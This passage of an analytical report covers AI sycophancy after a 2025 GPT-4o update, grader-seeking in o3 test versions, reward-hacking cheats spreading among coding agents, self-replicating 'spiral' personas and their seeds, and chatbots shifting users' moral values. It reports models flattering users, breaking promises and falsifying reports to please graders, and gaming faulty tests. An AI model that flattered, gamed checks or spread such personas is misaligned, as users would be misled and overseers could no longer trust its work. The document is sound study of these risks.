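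Selection removes a habit only if the habit is a disadvantage, so the argument relies on his further claim that AI systems would compete with people for resources. The argument also concerns a later stage than the present one. AI companies now depend heavily on their users, which is partly why their systems flatter them. A company needs its users to approve and come back, and they may do both without being better off.

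### How ratings and tests let a flattering model through

OpenAI has described one case of this in unusual detail. It released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by the following spring about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

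OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains that several reward signals score each answer during training, based on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's rules, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

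A small change in the weight given to user feedback could have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If feedback counts for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64. The two tie at 37.5 percent, and above that each round of training makes flattery more likely.

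User ratings partly reflect accuracy. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But the ratings of Claude's conversations suggest that users don't mark down errors they haven't noticed.

The tests before release should have caught the problem, but OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behavior looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. Four employees recalled that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to a New York Times passage quoted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*.

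Even a test that tracks accuracy well can leave things out, and repeated testing can make the omission worse. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models populations of beliefs that each have a test score and a separate true value. If developers keep selecting on the score, deceptive beliefs that score well can take over the population.

User tests probably shape a model less than training does. Training adjusts a model after every batch of scored answers. User tests only let a company choose among versions its engineers have already made, and OpenAI had made just five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. But the results of a user test can determine which version hundreds of millions of people get.

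OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the earlier version on the Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might favor accuracy, because people sometimes discover later that they got bad advice, but it would do little about mistakes they never discover.

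### What brings users back

Competition for users rewards return visits. Under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation. In the Khaleej Times reprint of the article, a spokesperson defended paying attention to returning users, saying "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to."

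Return visits may show that people find a chatbot useful, but people also return to things that do them no good. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes research that OpenAI conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may simply use it more, so ChatGPT may not have caused this. Still, a company that measures success by return visits will count its unhappiest users among its successes. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but OpenAI didn't act on this until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

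### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within hours, users were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. "A lot of smart people are assholes." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how most users felt.

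OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, but the dispute continued. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from the campaign up to March 2026. It also cites an OpenAI employee who called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

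On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, 641 days after its release. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity because the user total includes people on free accounts, who couldn't choose the model.

The episode partly bears out what Hendrycks expected, because GPT-4o's charm led people to defend it and delayed its retirement by six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which examines the campaign's claims, cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement could lead its users to oppose its retirement. But OpenAI still had enough control to retire GPT-4o, unlike a breeder with no control over the animals.

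Some of GPT-4o's traits outlasted it. OpenAI said that feedback from people who missed its warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is retention in Hendrycks's sense, since a later system can inherit a trait without being a copy of the earlier one. A warm model can still tell people that they are wrong, but warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in practice. *SPINE* (2026), a test of how models hold up under sustained pressure to agree, cites research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

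OpenAI gave users more control over ChatGPT's persona, letting them choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. These choices depend on taste and are only loosely connected with accuracy. Users who want criticism can ask for it, but those who would benefit most from it may be the least likely to ask.

### Do checkable tasks favor the truth?

Developers have made tasks that a computer can check a large part of training. This should reward being right more than seeming right, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how appealingly the model describes it.

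A model can learn to do what its users or developers want, or it can learn to do whatever the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what people want, the model's behavior doesn't show which it has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

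The researchers therefore wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader and OpenAI's leaders wanted different things, and trained two copies of each version on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

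| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and his colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Training made much less difference when two of those other authorities disagreed, so the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

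The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others. All the versions lacked safety training, so they may have behaved differently from the o3 that the public used. The gap between the copies also widened on a second test of honesty, in which a model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports. The researchers take this as evidence that the trend extends beyond coding, but they caution that a model may respond to graders in some settings and to something else in ordinary conversation.

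If the same tendency exists in conversation, its effect on accuracy will depend on what the grader rewards. A grader that checks arithmetic rewards correct sums, but if a preference model scores reassuring answers higher, a model that has become good at predicting what graders reward may give more reassurance. Training on checkable tasks thus favors the truth about things developers can check, but doesn't necessarily make a model truthful about anything else.

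### Have newer models become less sycophantic?

In the widest comparison over time, Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments that models gave for and against what a user was inclined to do. They tested models released up to September 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and every model gave more arguments in favor. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year).

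Tests of a single company's models have given similar results. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, so the score rose and then fell back close to where it started. Anthropic, however, reports declines in sycophancy from one generation of Claude to the next.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It tested how often 17 models reversed their position, and the rates ranged from 5.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7 percent for the small model Mistral-7B. Among the 12 models with a general capability score, the more capable ones were much less sycophantic. This doesn't contradict the flat trend, because the two studies measured different things. A model can keep its position and still give a user mostly arguments for what she already wants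 to do.

Even strong models give in when someone pushes hard enough. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models for advice on dementia care at five levels of pressure and scored the answers from 0 to 7. Between the lowest and highest levels, GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6, and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. At the highest level, Mistral Large helped carry out the proposed measure without mentioning the risks of deceiving a patient.

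Models also excuse bad behavior much more readily than people do. Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments on quarrels appeared in *Science* in March 2026, gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time, according to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study. The readers knew only one side of each quarrel and may have misjudged some, but they are unlikely to have been wrong half the time.

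Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a Stanford study of whether known weaknesses in language models had persisted. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses, including sycophancy, had grown worse. This is less encouraging than the flat trend, but both findings suggest that general progress has not fixed sycophancy. Sycophancy is also harder for users to detect than an invented reference, because they can't look up whether advice was too kind.

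### Which pressures have grown?

Business customers add to the pressure for accuracy. A company that uses AI to write software or keep accounts loses money when the output is wrong, and it can often measure the errors. Since AI developers often sell the same models to businesses and the public, people who use the models for advice should get some of the benefit. But a firm that uses a model to write code has little reason to care how it responds to someone's marital troubles, and a firm that runs a companion app may want a model that flatters.

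Companies' concern for their reputation helps limit flattery when it is obvious. OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after only three days. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. A model that flattered users as crudely as that version would now be less likely to be released. A slight bias toward the user's side would attract less attention, and users might like it.

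Published rules help critics hold a company to account, but they don't guarantee that its models will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the April update came out. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A model that follows it should not deceive users to please them. It is harder to say how the model should treat someone who plainly wants to hear only one side, because OpenAI regards instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

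The pressure to please has probably weakened since early 2025 where flattery is blatant or a wrong answer is easy to catch. It doesn't seem to have weakened for personal advice, since companies still benefit when people enjoy a conversation and return, and the measured bias toward the user's side has barely changed. Longer use could strengthen it. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it found no evidence that this happens broadly. Most measurements come from short conversations with no memory of earlier ones, so they may miss much of what happens when someone consults the same chatbot for years.

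## Can ideas spread among AI systems without depending on people?

A chatbot that flatters its users still depends on their approval, so their reactions partly influence what it tells them. AI agents that read one another's messages can pass an idea along without any person reacting to it. Kulveit explains the danger with a comparison from epidemiology.

A germ that makes people sicker may spread faster, for example because they cough more, but it stops spreading if they die or stay in bed. Biologists call this the trade-off between virulence and transmission. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit contrasts COVID, which spread widely partly because most patients survived, with Ebola, which kills too many of its hosts too quickly. He thinks a similar limit explains why the harmful ideologies that last tend to direct their harm at other groups.

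He argues that this limit does not apply when a germ lives mainly in another species. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, yet it persists because it spreads among dogs, bats and other animals. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, their success would no longer depend on how they affected people.

### A model of harm and spread

A simple model shows when this argument works. Let α be the harm an idea does, measured as the rate at which it removes people as hosts by ruining, exhausting or killing them. People also drop the idea for other reasons, such as boredom, at a rate m. On average, then, a person carries the idea for a time of 1/(m + α). Suppose that harm also helps the idea spread, though with diminishing returns. An idea that keeps people posting all night wears them out, but it reaches more readers. If each host passes the idea on at a rate of b√α, where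 b is a constant, the number of new hosts per host is:

R = b√α/(m + α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives m + α = 2α, so R is highest when α equals m, which is when harm removes hosts as fast as all other causes combined. R is lower for milder ideas because they spread more slowly, and for more harmful ones because they lose their hosts sooner. The formula is crude, since it implies that a completely harmless idea would not spread at all, but it captures the trade-off between spreading quickly and keeping hosts.

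If AI systems carry the idea instead, harming people doesn't remove any hosts, so the α in the denominator disappears. This leaves R = b√α/m, which keeps rising as harm increases. But if harm to people doesn't help the idea spread among AI systems either, R is b/m, whatever α is. The table uses b = 4 and m = 1, and its values can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

| Harm to people (α) | People carry it, harm aids spread | AI carries it, harm aids spread | AI carries it, harm has no effect on spread |
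|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 8 | 4 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 4 |

In the discussion of Kulveit's talk, a commenter asked why ideas that don't need the Xhosa to spread would be hostile to them and not merely indifferent. The last column supports that objection, but indifferent ideas could still harm people. Cowpox and rabies both live mainly in animals and hardly depend on people to spread, yet cowpox usually gives people a few sores and rabies kills them. Ideas that spread only among AI systems might vary just as widely in how much they harm people, and selection would not remove the terrible ones.

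Selection would favor harm, as in the third column, only if hurting people helped an idea spread among machines. It is hard to think of how this could happen unless people were involved, for example by paying for computing power or posting on the idea's behalf. But someone who has gone bankrupt can't pay, so α would return to the denominator. The exception is an idea that takes one large contribution from each person while AI systems keep it going between contributions. It could ruin every supporter and still spread, as long as it kept finding new ones.

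This could matter even if most hosts were people. Suppose nine in ten new hosts are people and one in ten is an AI system, regardless of whether a person or an AI system passes the idea on. R is then a weighted average of the second and third columns. It is 2.2 when α is 1 and 2.7 when α is 25, so the far more harmful idea spreads more. This result assumes that more harm keeps helping an idea spread, even at such extremes, which may not be true of any real idea.

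### The spiral personas

In the spring of 2025, some chatbot users began posting online on behalf of AI personas they said they had awakened. Adele Lopez described the phenomenon that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She called the AIs spiral personas because so many of them wrote about spirals, which seemed to stand for consciousness, unity and growth.

In a typical case, someone had long conversations with GPT-4o, and a persona emerged that claimed to be self-aware. The pair, which users called a "dyad," posted manifestos together, while the user's earlier interests faded from the account. Dyads then took on projects, such as campaigning for AI rights, starting a forum, or publishing "seeds" or "spores." Seeds were short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, while spores held enough information to restore a particular persona. Many of the manifestos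 were explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them produced the intended sort of persona.

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI first withdrew the model. Heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible, but romantic role-play with AI did not. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and some users seemed to benefit. She nevertheless judged most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs.

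Lopez gathered her cases by hand from hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, so she could not say how common the personas were or how most of their users fared. Her search could not find people who talked to a persona only in private, so it was bound to turn up personas that encouraged posting.

The resemblance between cases also doesn't prove that the ideas spread from one to another. Some users were upset to find strangers posting what they had taken for private insights, and Lopez took this as a sign that the themes had arisen independently. Thousands of people who have similar conversations with the same model may get similar answers without copying one another. The seeds are better evidence of copying, because people published them and others used them.

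People were needed at nearly every step. They opened the conversations, pasted in the seeds and published the results. Some personas exchanged coded messages that their users probably couldn't read, but the users still had to relay the messages.

One reader objected that the comparison with parasites leaves out why people did all this. If they believed that a conscious being needed their help, it was natural to post on its behalf. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that something can be a parasite even if its host means well, and that the personas had also inflated their users' sense of importance. Her reply defends the label, but the reader was right that predicting which personas will spread requires knowing what people see in them, which helps determine b in the model.

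### Douglas's predictions

Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to make the comparison testable. In *Persona Parasitology*, published in early 2026, he argues that the parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that harms people.

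Douglas expects the amount of harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. In a long private relationship, the user has to stay well enough to keep coming back. A user who promotes the persona online has to be well enough to post, although a public breakdown might attract attention. If the pattern spreads through training data, it can keep spreading even if the user collapses once the text is online. If it passes directly between AI systems, he writes, "there's no selection against virulence to humans." He is unsure whether such patterns would become harmful, but he notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. However, those pandemics did most of their damage by spreading from person to person, when harming the host too much could again limit the spread.

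One of Douglas's four predictions was that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to one route or audience. He said that if the personas still had the same style, behavior and audience by late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) reports that delusions linked to AI often have a technological and spiritual theme, with belief in AI consciousness prominent. This resembles what Lopez described, but it is weak evidence against the prediction because it concerns psychiatric cases, which she considered related to the spiral personas but distinct from them. Douglas also said it would count against him if personas used several routes at once, and Lopez had already found users who maintained a close relationship with a persona, promoted it online and wrote manifestos for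 future models. However, he allowed that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, and it has shrunk.

Douglas also predicted that personas would converge on features that help them spread, such as a desire for continuity and calls for AI rights, while decorative features like the spiral would change. But he thought the spiral itself might help personas spread. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Mind Viruses* that such themes help. They had a language model write messages designed to spread among AI agents, and the messages repeatedly included themes of resonance, consciousness and persistence. Messages without these themes generally spread somewhat less well. But the themes were already about as common in newly written messages as in those that had survived selection. Models seem to associate this kind of language with spreading ideas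 even before selection, so Lopez's cases may resemble each other more because of what the models had learned than because of evolution.

His third prediction was that if AI companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would evolve within months to evade suppression. OpenAI trained its models not to support awakened personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to *persona self replication experiment*, an online post about these personas, this ended the wave, although the seeds are still available. Some users tried to move their personas to other models, but the copies were generally poor. There is little sign that better-disguised personas replaced them, though these would be hard to notice. The post attributes OpenAI's success to its control of the model, its willingness to act and the fact that no other developer offered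 the personas a refuge. In a laboratory test described in the same post, a persona moved to other models fairly faithfully when it had help from a more capable AI system and access to training tools.

The fourth prediction was that many cases would be quiet and nearly harmless, some would be dramatic, and few would fall in between. Douglas was particularly unsure of this one. Testing it would require counting the quiet cases, which people seldom notice.

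So far, the comparison with parasites has not predicted much. The wave of personas ended mainly because OpenAI withdrew the model that hosted them. To the extent that reports of harm prompted that decision, the personas disappeared sooner because they harmed people, even though their host was a machine.

### What passes through training data

A persona can also reach new models through training without anyone planning it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a persona called Sydney, famous for its unusual attitude to people. Microsoft suppressed it within weeks, but by then people had posted Sydney's words on blogs and social networks, newspapers had written about it, and developers were gathering this text for training.

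Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, asked 12 models to write children's fables about pairs of animals, many of them as hidden metaphors for relations between people and AI. Each model wrote some fables as itself, some under Bing's original instructions and some after being told only "You are Sydney." The collection contains 4,536 texts. Newer models could play Sydney from the name alone because their training data included text about it.

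The original Sydney had a habit of repeating nearly identical phrases, probably because of a fault in how Microsoft's system chose its words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which doesn't have that fault, did the same thing when playing Sydney in a fable about a turtle and a hedgehog. If this is typical, AI systems can copy traits that began as accidents in another system. Milička and Bednářová present this as an example and did not measure how closely the newer versions of Sydney resemble the original.

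These models can play Sydney as a role without the persona taking over. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet received Bing's original instructions, it replied that it was Claude but still wrote the fable. Sydney has also persisted mostly because people found it interesting enough to write about, and somebody still has to ask a model for it. Milička and Bednářová point out that people are involved somewhere in producing practically all machine-written text outside such experiments.

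Traits can also pass between models through text that never mentions those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. Another model trained on these numbers sometimes came to like cats too. If harmful attitudes regularly spread this way, developers could not filter them out by reading the text.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found this effect to be fragile. It occurred when they trained a small add-on to a model, but not when they adjusted all of the model's numbers. It also depended heavily on wording. In one test with wolves, a model answered "wolf" about 50 percent of the time if the conversation opened with the same standard instructions as the training examples. Without any instructions, the figure was 13 percent, not far above the 9 percent for a model with no such training. They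 could test only openly available models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in models trained through OpenAI's own service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Developers decide what goes into training, so this route still depends on people, even if they don't know what they are passing on.

### Agents that copy one another

AI agents can learn from one another much faster, because they only have to read each other's messages. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that groups of language models can develop conventions this way. Pairs of models earned a reward if they chose the same name for something, and whole groups settled on one name without central direction. A group could also develop a strong preference that its members didn't show individually. People designed the game and its rewards but didn't choose the winning name.

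Papadopoulos and his colleagues tested whether ideas could travel further. An agent carrying an idea exchanged messages with a new agent. The researchers then erased the conversation, so the idea survived only if the new agent had saved it in its files. Some ideas lasted ten such steps. In several chains, the agents kept passing a message on at the same rate even as its original meaning faded. A message about AI rights lost the part about rights, leaving only a practice of recognizing and recording other minds. A message about American dominance turned into remarks about the computer system the agents were using.

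These exchanges involved no human hosts, yet harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones such as a love of whales. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread, and agents that received it often talked the others out of the idea. The table has no column for this case, in which harm to people makes an idea less likely to spread because models refuse to adopt it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so people can influence which ideas survive among AI systems without being hosts. This protects people only from harm that a model can recognize. An agent might refuse to spread a call for AI supremacy but still pass on slightly bad advice about raising children.

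The researchers also had to design these ideas and plant them in the first agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a behavior that sometimes arose by itself. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass was to write code that tricked it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

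When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted," 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. They wrote their own code rather than simply pasting in the teammate's, so the idea of cheating had spread between agents.

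Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, and nearly all were marked "rejected," but 34 percent of the agents that later saw them cheated too. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single unlabeled cheat. One warning reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

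Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12 percent when they did. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

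This is strong evidence that agents copy one another, but weaker evidence that they form a lasting culture. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in a different experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. Results also differed by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

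### Moltbook

It is unclear how much Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, shows about what agents would do if people mostly left them alone. Within days of its opening on 28 January 2026, agents were founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were running them. People could also post while pretending to be agents.

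Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish what agents posted on their own from what their owners prompted. The software that most of the agents used wakes them at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests that an agent is acting alone, and irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted regularly, 54.8 percent posted irregularly, and the rest were unclear. Li traced six of the site's viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that appeared to have human involvement, and the site's own suggestions had encouraged a fifth.

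Timing is an imperfect guide to human involvement, since a technical fault can also make an agent's posts irregular. But when the site shut down for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents, the accounts that had posted irregularly tended to return first, as one would expect if people were watching them closely. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues more cautiously that public posts can't show how much of this activity people prompted.

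The agents also had little effect on one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes "interaction without influence," in which agents ignored feedback and kept writing much as they had before. According to Li, almost 94 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, so there was little extended conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the activity on the site may have been a thin imitation of human social media. Papadopoulos and his colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas there, but no evidence that any were very successful.

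Vaid's agents may have copied one another so much more readily because copying helped them finish a task. A teammate's cheat showed them how to get their work accepted, while a post about a lobster religion didn't help an agent do anything. If this explanation is right, ideas will spread fastest among agents that work together, and the ideas that spread most will be those that get work past the people or programs that check it. People still write most of the checks, so they can change what spreads, but only if they notice that the work is bad.

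## How could human values change, and when would the change be a loss?

Whether a piece of work is bad depends on what people want from it, and AI could also change what they want. People might pick up moral judgments, or just phrasing, from the AI systems they consult. They might keep a value but lose out to competitors who have dropped it. Or they might come to believe in whatever competition already pushes them to do. Researchers have begun to test the first possibility in experiments, but the case for the other two still rests mostly on argument.

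### Moral advice from a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. They discussed four other acts with a second chatbot that kept the conversation off morality.

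High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only about half of the participants had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The researchers say the effect grew over time, but the changes during those two weeks were not statistically significant. Participants changed their minds much less about how severely to punish the acts. They found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the manipulation, though the evidence is indirect.

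People who rate something twice tend to give a less extreme answer the second time, which could produce a similar result. Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled out this explanation. The comparison with the second chatbot would hardly have revealed the effect, because those ratings averaged 5.4 and so weren't extreme to begin with.

In a larger study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. In the main experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Each dilemma was about whether to harm somebody for some benefit. The benefit was large in half of the dilemmas and small in the rest, so the researchers could distinguish people who reject harm as such from people who weigh it against the benefit.

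Each chatbot moved people toward its own theory. The group that had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on attachment to rules than the other group, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.90. This means its average member scored higher than about 82 percent of the other group. Two weeks later, d was 0.53, and the percentage was about 70. This gap had shrunk by two fifths, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. Participants also answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers without having adopted a principle.

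The second experiment partly addresses this. 274 Americans talked to one of the chatbots or to neither, then considered 11 proposed policies that the conversations had not mentioned, including mandatory vaccination, compulsory organ donation and restrictions on guns. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, and a statistical analysis linked this to less willingness to vote for any of the policies. The researchers suggest that people who worry about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. The other chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what they will be.

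### Influence that nobody asked for

Those chatbots were all instructed to persuade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) instead tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Their 200 American participants wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas and filled in a standard questionnaire about values after each dilemma. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with a chatbot for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed text based on the same models' output.

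Compared with people who had only read, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to obligations to others. Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. The effect was about the same for all three chatbots and had practically disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. The table compares this effect with those of the persuasive chatbots.

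| What the chatbot did | Effect right afterward | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Argued that an act was less bad | −0.5 points out of 9 | −0.7 points after two weeks |
| Argued that an act was worse | +1.2 points out of 9 | +1.5 points after two weeks |
| Argued from moral rules | d = 0.90 | d = 0.53 after two weeks |
| Argued from consequences | d = 0.98 | d = 0.73 after two weeks |
| Helped people think, without advice | d = 0.37 to 0.51 | about zero by the next task |

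The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain some of the difference. Nobody in the study talked to a person, and a friend might have had the same effect. The participants all moved in the same direction, but the researchers didn't detect that people's rankings of their values became more alike. A study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

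A shift in values that fades within minutes can still do harm, because people make decisions with the values that are on their minds at the time. Someone who consults a chatbot before every difficult decision could act a little more selfishly each time, even though a questionnaire on an ordinary day would show no change in her values.

AI writing suggestions can also change people's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The researchers biased the writing assistant toward one side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* says people's opinions moved about half a point toward that side on a five-point scale, even if they rejected the suggestions. Warning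 them about the bias made little difference.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with such an assistant spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and developing the ones on the screen. Somebody who rejects a suggestion has still thought about it, perhaps instead of thinking of something else. This makes it harder to interpret a more hopeful result from *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), in which people relied less on an assistant's suggestions after seeing a summary of its supposed values. They may have resisted the assistant's influence or only accepted less of its text.

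### How little anyone knows about the long run

None of these experiments tracked people's moral views for much more than two weeks, though values normally change over years. The study of Claude conversations found no sign of actual distortion in value judgments, but it didn't follow anyone over time.

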